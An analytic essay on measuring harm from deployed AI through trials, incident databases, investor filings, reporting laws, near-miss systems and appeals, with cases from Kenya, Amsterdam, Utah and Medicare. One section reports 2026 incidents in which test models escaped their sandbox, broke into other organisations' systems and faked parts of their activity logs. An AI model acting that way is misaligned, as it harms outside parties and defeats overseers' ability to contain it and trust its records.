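The paper's abstract states that AI assistance "was safe," and the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, repeats this. In the discussion section, however, Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence," and that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The discussion is right, and people who read only the abstract or the press release will come away with a stronger claim than the data support.

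The doctors on the panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from the AI that came with a red signal and judged 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases. The trial therefore measured the harm from the AI and its users together, and a clinic whose staff follow all the advice could get a different result.

An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians using AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 visits, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. In the later trial, the panel also gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the AI, but there was no clear reduction in treatment failures. This may be because most errors don't hurt anyone within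 two weeks, or because the trial was too small to detect the benefit.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home without warning. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

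The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age. The city completed rights and data protection assessments and consulted its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved.

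Comments from the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Two months later, the city's first test found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team then reweighted the training data so that past cases of non-Western applicants with serious errors counted for less and similar cases of Western applicants counted for more. After this change, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

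The city also did something that few organisations do, which was to test its caseworkers for bias in the same way.

| Who or what chose the applications | Groups more often wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First version of the model, 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
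| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

The live pilot ran from April to July 2023, according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The city could therefore compare the model with the caseworkers without randomly assigning applicants to one or the other. An employee checked each application the model flagged before anyone could investigate the applicant.

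The model was meant to flag fewer people than the caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and it was no better at choosing the applications that needed scrutiny. Bias had also returned, in the opposite direction. Reporters later had the city run their tests on its data and found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city hadn't checked.

Nobody has fully explained why the results changed. One plausible reason is that the training data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants, and a model that is fair on the first group can be unfair on the second.

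In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, cancelled the project. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still contains the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do.

The people involved drew very different lessons.

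- Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.
- Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had objected that balancing the model for one characteristic could leave it unfair to combinations, such as migrant women. De Zwart also thinks it is wrong to judge people by predictions about their behaviour, however accurate the model is.
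- Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that cancelling it meant going back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than people.
- Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, worries that all the protocols distracted officials from political questions, such as whether profiling is justified at all. A colleague of IJmker's suggested that the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person.

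On the evidence, cancelling Smart Check was reasonable even if Chen is right about the double standard. It was supposed to do better than caseworkers, and it didn't. The pilot covered only 1,600 applications, so its estimates of bias for particular groups were probably imprecise, but the city didn't need precise estimates to see that the promised improvement was missing. The pilot doesn't show that every such model would fail, or that the caseworkers' methods are sound. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and has postponed it several times.

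### Utah's staged prescriptions

Some companies limit the harm from a new system by loosening human control in stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face. The AI may prescribe only treatments that go on the skin.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. If no patient was harmed, and any harm would have been noticed, the rule of three would give these upper bounds on the rate of harm.

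| Patients | Physician's role | Upper bound on the harm rate at the end of the stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each prescription afterwards | 0.6% |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients. If so, it would end at about patient 600, with a bound of 0.5%.

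Staging works well against gross failures. If the AI got 10% of prescriptions wrong in ways a physician could see, it would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of getting through the first 100 patients without a visible error, and the physician would stop the bad prescriptions before they reached a pharmacy. Staging works less well against moderate error rates. If the AI got 1% wrong, that chance would be 37%.

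The 0.6% bound is also too low for the AI alone. During the first stage, a physician can correct a bad prescription before it hurts anyone, so a clean record shows only that the AI and the physician are safe together. Only 400 of the first 500 patients get a prescription from the AI alone, and if none of them were harmed, the bound would be 0.75%. The first stage can still show how often physicians changed the AI's decisions, which is evidence about the AI itself.

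Physicians would miss some harms even if they reviewed every case. They would have the same photos and answers as the AI, so they wouldn't know about a pregnancy or an allergy that the patient didn't mention. A reviewer may also agree too readily after seeing the AI's recommendation. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients could catch bad reactions, but someone who has a reaction and cancels the subscription may never report it. It might take months to become obvious that the problem wasn't acne, or that the treatment was too weak to prevent scarring. And if one patient in 10,000 had a severe allergic reaction, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in the first 500 patients.

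After that, how quickly physicians find a new mistake depends on how many prescriptions they sample. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, physicians check 20 of them, and a software update introduces a mistake that affects one prescription in 200. Each weekly sample would have about a 10% chance of including a mistake. Finding the first one would take around ten weeks on average, and by then about 50 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

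The state requires monthly reports, which Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of AI Policy, says include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring the risks and specifies that it is not a state endorsement. The pilot has no comparison group, so it won't show whether the AI does better or worse than a dermatologist. A simple improvement would be to have physicians write their own prescriptions for a random sample of patients before seeing the AI's.

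A stage should also end only when the system has met a standard, not just when it has treated enough patients. Another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews existing prescriptions, has such a rule. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Even so, an AI that passed with four disagreements in the first 250 cases could have a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

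A third company's pilot shows why the thresholds matter. Doctronic's AI has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes since January 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot in April. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the AI would have to show consistent safety before this changed.

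Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. Without the staging, the other 9% could have gone straight to a pharmacy. Those recommendations were not necessarily harmful, since the physician may be wrong or the difference may be trivial. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have been inclined to agree. The state has started an independent review.

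### What trials miss

Rare harms are the hardest for a trial to detect. Suppose a harm normally affects one person in 10,000, and researchers want to show that an AI system doesn't double the rate. A non-inferiority trial would need about 124,000 people per group, more than the MASAI trial enrolled in total. Few companies will pay for a trial of that size, so evidence about rare harms has to come mostly from records of ordinary use.

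Slow harm is difficult to detect in a trial because the trial has to end. Two weeks is long enough to see whether an infection clears up but not whether someone's undiagnosed diabetes gets worse. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that relying on AI could erode clinicians' skills. That erosion might do no visible harm until the system went down, years after the trial.

Trials usually follow only the people who take part, so they can miss harm to others. If an AI adviser led clinics to prescribe more antibiotics, their patients might recover while resistant bacteria spread to people who had never visited. The Kenyan trial showed no sign of this problem, with no clear difference in how often officers gave antibiotics to feverish patients. Participants can also differ from the people who will use the system later. The same trial left out patients who needed emergency care, couldn't give consent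 or couldn't be reached for follow-up, and some of them may be the easiest to harm.

Developers often replace a model before the results of its trial appear. MASAI needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers, and its final results came out more than four years after the first women took part. It tested version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, and both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, two radiologists read any mammogram with the top score, so the new version would probably be at least as safe, unless it gives so many healthy women the top score that it overloads the radiologists.

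The Kenyan trial has the same problem because it tested GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026. A newer model probably gives better advice, but clinicians might also trust it more and check it less, and a test of the model alone wouldn't show whether they do. Penda could measure the overall effect by giving each major update to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians for a few weeks and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other half.

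## Incident and near-miss records

Harms that are too rare or too slow for a trial to detect may still appear in records of ordinary use. When an operator cites a short list of incidents as evidence that its system is safe, the list may be short because few people were harmed or because most harms went unrecorded.

### How a harm becomes a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a series of filters. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part and record it. The record then has to reach someone willing to report it. Finally, the people who run the database have to find the report and accept that it fits their definition of an incident.

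One example of a harm that rarely gets recorded is a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. An applicant knows that the bank refused the loan but can't see that it also refused the neighbours. Nobody has the money to sue, and no journalist writes about it. The bank eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

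A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user gets into incident records much more easily, because the user knows which product wrote it and a screenshot can spread within hours.

The losses multiply, as they did in the earlier benefits example. The table follows 1,000 harms of each kind, using invented figures.

| Step | Shocking chatbot replies | Unfair credit scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harm occurs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
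| Somebody notices it | 900 | 200 |
| Somebody links it to AI | 900 | 20 |
| Somebody reports it publicly | 180 | 2 |
| The database accepts it | 90 | 1 |

Anyone who compared the final counts would conclude that chatbots do 90 times as much harm, although both systems harmed people equally often.

Automated monitoring misses some incidents, even inside a technology company. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. When customers notice a problem, they usually tell the business they bought from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll on faulty products, in which consumers told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A company that sells an AI product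 may therefore know about many harms that its regulator doesn't.

An accepted report may still be hard to find. The AI Incident Database offers several schemes for classifying incidents, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. A researcher who filters the database for financial losses will miss unlabelled entries that involve them.

### Databases built from the news

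The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are the best-known public collections, and both depend mainly on news stories. By mid-2026, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents. The OECD monitor listed 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit reports. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, and most contributors send in a story because they happened to read it. Human editors decide what to include and group reports of the same event. The database also accepts reports of events that nearly caused harm.

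The OECD monitor is largely automatic. Software gathers clusters of news articles, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. If newspapers cover an event again more than four days later, the monitor may list it as a new event. This can greatly inflate the count, because a death may lead to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement, each with its own coverage. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

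The double counting doesn't make up for harms the press never covers. Both databases favour dramatic events reported in English and miss much of the harm to poor or remote communities. Some cases of algorithmic discrimination enter the databases through lawsuits or academic studies. Criminal misuse is hard to record because fraudsters don't announce their attempts and nobody reports the ones that fail.

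An entry is good evidence that a type of harm can happen, and its details can help other operators prevent it. After duplicates are removed, the total gives a minimum for the harm that occurred but not a maximum, so having few entries is weak evidence that a product causes limited harm.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues compared the entries they had found in the AI Incident Database with an estimate of how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them.

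No company publishes the number of Americans who use chatbots each week, so the estimate combines several sources. It starts with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States. Dividing the number of American users by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots gives roughly 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.

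OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 243 million users would include about 365,000 people having such conversations each week.

OpenAI had also graded its models' answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues used those grades to estimate that 60% of responses were poor until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

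| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations with a poor response | 60% | 33% |

Someone who looked only at the database would think the problem had become six times worse. By the estimates, total harm grew about 1.7 times while the number of conversations tripled. Harm per conversation therefore fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7.)

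The estimates rest on some large assumptions:

- People use other chatbots in the same way as ChatGPT, and those chatbots respond about as well. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, may be quite different.
- The 0.15% figure from October 2025 also holds for the previous 22 months.
- Each person counted in a week had one such conversation.
- ChatGPT handled ordinary conversations about suicide as badly as the difficult ones that OpenAI chose for its tests.

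The last assumption probably makes the number of poor responses too high. But the fall to 0.56 would still be right if OpenAI's tests exaggerated the failure rate by the same factor in both years. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because the grades are OpenAI's own.

Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction, and each estimate of the number of conversations by a factor of 1.5. They then gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating" (use grows while harm per use falls), 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating" (both rise). The data therefore slightly favour an improvement, though the factors of two and 1.5 are themselves rough judgements.

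Comparing whole years also hides a decline within 2025. By the same method, poor responses would have fallen from roughly 600,000 in July to about 130,000 in December, even though more people were using chatbots. The annual total rose because the worse models were in use for most of the year.

Most of the four million poor responses probably had no physical consequences, while the databases mainly record cases in which somebody died or was hurt. Researchers would need to follow users after the conversation to find out how many people chatbots have injured, and none of these sources includes such follow-up.

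### Reports from the people affected

Users sometimes find a fault before the company does. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, and people soon complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this worked because the fault affected almost everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A fault that affects only a few people may never attract attention. The paper proposes permanent systems through which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience. An administrator groups similar reports and acts when enough of them point to the same problem. For example, a hospital might learn from its staff that an AI note-taking tool tends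 to make mistakes when patients have to take medicine on a schedule.

The United States does something similar for vaccines. Patients and doctors report possible side effects, and officials investigate when they receive more reports of one than they would expect. A single report proves very little, because people also fall ill by coincidence after a vaccination.

Incident reports are better at revealing a problem than at measuring it. Suppose half of the complaints about a bank's lending software come from a district with a tenth of the applicants. The software may be treating that district unfairly, or a local newspaper may have told its readers how to complain. The bank would have to check a random sample of decisions from each district to find out. A reporting system also needs a rule requiring operators to tell people about their use of AI.

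### What companies tell their investors

Companies with shares traded in the United States must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describe the risks a reasonable investor would consider important. These filings are public, and a company can face legal action for misleading statements in them. In principle, they could reveal harms that the company would rather not publicise.

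In *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues compared such filings with recorded incidents. They merged three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. For 1,901 of these, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, and a human coder who checked samples mostly agreed with the main model.

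| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Whether companies disclosed a risk depended heavily on who was harmed. They disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, in November 2024 Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of risk that Alphabet did disclose in its filings. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet disclosed no risk of that kind in any filing.

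Even for the 50% of incidents that count as disclosed, the disclosures contain little about actual harm. Incidents are matched to disclosures only by type of risk, so a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate content can cover hundreds of different events. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The drop may mean that companies take more risks seriously, or that their lawyers have added more warnings.

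These filings exist to protect investors, so the omissions don't mean that companies broke the law. The study leaves out 6,771 incidents that involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI is one of the companies left out, though it had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Because the incidents come from news-based databases, the study can't show how many harms the companies knew about that never became public. Still, a customer or regulator who finds no incidents in a company's filings can conclude almost nothing about whether its AI hurts people.

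### What companies must report

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that make some companies tell the government about serious AI incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | High-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models | The most powerful models | The most powerful models |
| Threshold | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after tampering with or theft of a model, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Same as California |
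| Deadline | High-risk systems: 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise. General-purpose models: "without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Publicity | Reports go to authorities, with no duty to publish them | Reports are confidential; the state writes a yearly anonymised summary | No duty to publish reports |
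| Near misses | Not covered | Only deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| In force | Partly | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The thresholds lead to some odd results. If a company learned that its chatbot had contributed to a user's suicide, it would probably have to report this in the EU, where the definition includes events in which AI "directly or indirectly" leads to a death. It probably wouldn't have to under SB 53, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Assembly gives that threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

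Incident reports that developers file with California are exempt from the state's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The governor and legislature receive a yearly summary of them, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If a developer says it has reported no critical incidents, outsiders can't look up its reports to check.

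In the EU, only the duties for general-purpose models clearly apply now. They took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and became enforceable a year later, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Companies whose models pose what the AI Act calls "systemic risk" must therefore report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

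The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide benefit claims, to December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. It is less clear whether the delay affects Article 73, which contains the reporting duty for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the delayed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so companies probably don't have to report under Article 73 yet. If benefits software wrongly cut off hundreds of European claimants this winter, its maker would probably have no duty under the AI Act to tell anyone.

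Small differences in the wording of a reporting law can determine what companies report. Wei and Heim describe research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%.

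### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models, which had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

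Hugging Face could therefore record the harm but couldn't say whose system had caused it. If the models had broken into a company with weaker monitoring, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed.

Other cases became public through company disclosures or press reports. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), the European Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the website but wouldn't say when.

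None of these cases came to light through California's reporting law. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident clearly doesn't fit the attack, since no public account mentions a death or an injury or suggests damage near $1 billion. Late amendments had limited some categories to events that cause actual harm, according to another analysis for the California Assembly (2025). Without those amendments, losing control of the models might have been enough to require a report.

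It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour". KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and outside investigators found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to the faked logs, though the increase in catastrophic risk would still be hard to prove.

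The Office of Emergency Services defends the threshold by saying the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, but less convincing when a developer loses control of its models and they attack another company, because officials would want that kind of warning before a catastrophe. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

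OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this notification but may not require it for future incidents. Hennis doubts that the German website incident met the EU threshold, because nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

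The fullest public account of the Hugging Face attack comes from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report is useful evidence about the models' behaviour, but it can't show whether OpenAI ignored earlier warnings.

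### How aviation learns from near misses

The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it announced that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted on a public website. If nobody was harmed, this was a near miss, and the EU and Californian rules would probably not have required a report.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of near misses in American aviation since 1975. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs towards another plane, but both crews notice in time. The pilot can send an account to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and has no power to punish the pilot.

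NASA's analysts remove details that could identify the people involved, look for recurring hazards and send out warnings. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, with some exceptions, such as accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns about an unintentional mistake in another way, a pilot who reported it promptly can usually still avoid a fine or suspension. This immunity excludes deliberate misconduct so that nobody can use a report to escape the consequences of it.

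The system has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim credit its success partly to these protections and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. They also say it has revealed hazards that no other source did.

Near misses are useful mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An operator with no recorded injuries can only use the zero-count formula to put an upper bound on its injury rate, but it may have records of hundreds of near misses that show how an injury could happen.

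Reports can also rise while safety improves. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 near misses in a year and staff report 5% of them, or 50. The hospital then fixes the most common faults and stops blaming people who come forward. The next year it has 500 near misses, but staff report 40% of them, so reports rise to 200. A manager who rewarded departments for having few reports would encourage staff to report near misses as rarely as they did in the first year.

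A rise in near-miss reports could mean that hospital staff are reporting more of what happens or that the hospital has become more dangerous. The rate of serious injury helps to distinguish the two, because serious injuries are harder to overlook. If near-miss reports rise while that rate falls, staff are probably reporting more. If both rise, the hospital may have become more dangerous.

### What an AI equivalent would need

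Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends making near-miss reports compulsory and including events during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes that governments try out "safe harbor" rules to protect companies that report early and candidly.

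A reporting system modelled on aviation's would need someone other than the regulator to receive the reports. It would also need a clear definition of a near miss, such as "an AI agent acted outside its permissions, and either a safeguard or luck prevented harm". Analysts would need the AI system's logs, because a model's operator may not understand why it misbehaved. GovAI therefore wants governments to specify which data developers must keep. Developers would then have to fix the fault and share what they learned with competitors.

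Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would cooperate as airlines have. AI developers compete fiercely and keep technical details secret, and their employees rarely have unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting schemes. American railways copied the aviation system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Fear of legal trouble could also discourage AI companies. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), and other developers may decide to disclose as little as possible.

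Protecting companies from all consequences would leave people who have been harmed with no way to hold them responsible. Wei and Heim note that few systems manage to both encourage learning and punish wrongdoing, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. One sensible division would be to require reports to a regulator for harm and the most serious near misses, and to provide a confidential channel for everything else. Individual engineers could use that channel even if their employer preferred not to report.

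An operator can, without waiting for a national system, estimate how many errors its own checks miss. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to draft refusals, and two caseworkers independently check the same 10,000 drafts before any letter goes out. One finds 150 wrongful refusals and the other finds 120, with 90 on both lists. The first caseworker found 90 of the second's 120, or 75%. If that caseworker finds 75% of all the errors, there are about 150/0.75, or 200. Together the two found 180, so about 20 wrongful refusals would still have reached claimants.

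This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the errors the second caseworker found were no easier for the first to spot than any others. But both caseworkers will tend to find obvious errors and miss subtle ones, so the true number of missed errors is probably higher than 20.

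## Appeals, complaints and redress

When an operator's own checks miss a wrong decision, the person affected may be able to appeal or complain. An appeal process provides redress, which means correcting the decision and repairing the damage it did. It also gives others a sample of the system's decisions that someone has re-examined.

Appeals are a skewed sample because people decide whether to file them. If a company reports that only 1% of its customers appealed, it may have made very few mistakes, or it may have made appealing so difficult that nearly everyone gave up.

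### What to measure

Outsiders need six figures to judge how well an appeal process does both jobs.

| Measure | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Share of people told that AI was used | How many people could suspect the software |
| Appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people appeal | How many decisions get a second look |
| Overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse in whole or part | How often the second look gives a different answer |
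| Time to correction | How long the harm lasted |
| Share of the loss repaired, including knock-on costs such as debts | How much of the harm remains |
| Share of similar cases reopened | Whether people who didn't appeal also got help |

Operators often leave out the last measure, although software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a faulty rule makes an agency wrongly refuse 5,000 people. If 100 of them appeal and the agency pays them in full within a week, it can truthfully report a quick and generous appeal process. The other 4,900 still have nothing unless the agency reopens their cases.

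### Medicare Advantage in 2024

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. Many of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the cover. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer can keep more money by approving less care. Doctors have to ask the insurer's permission before providing many expensive services, a requirement called prior authorization.

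Medicare Advantage insurers received 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 7.7% of them in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy research group KFF. The table shows what happened to the denied requests.

| | Number | Share of denials |
| --- | --- | --- |
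| Denied | 4.1 million | 100% |
| Never appealed | About 3.6 million | 88.5% |
| Appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned at least partly on appeal | About 380,000 | 9% |

Insurers overturned 80.7% of the denials that people appealed. If every unappealed denial was correct, about 9% of all denials were wrong. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, the share was 81%, or about 3.3 million denials. If every unappealed denial was wrong, the share was 98%.

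We can't tell from these data where in that range the true share lies. Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, which would put the true share well below 81%. But a patient may drop a good case because they are too ill to pursue it or their doctor has no time for the paperwork. Even the 9% isn't a firm minimum. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, so the first refusal could have been reasonable, though the patient still had to wait.

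The rules of the appeal process also affect the overturn rate. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to reconsider carefully. American insurers in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and in the marketplaces where people buy their own cover face no such automatic review, and they overturn fewer denials. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 overturn rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces.

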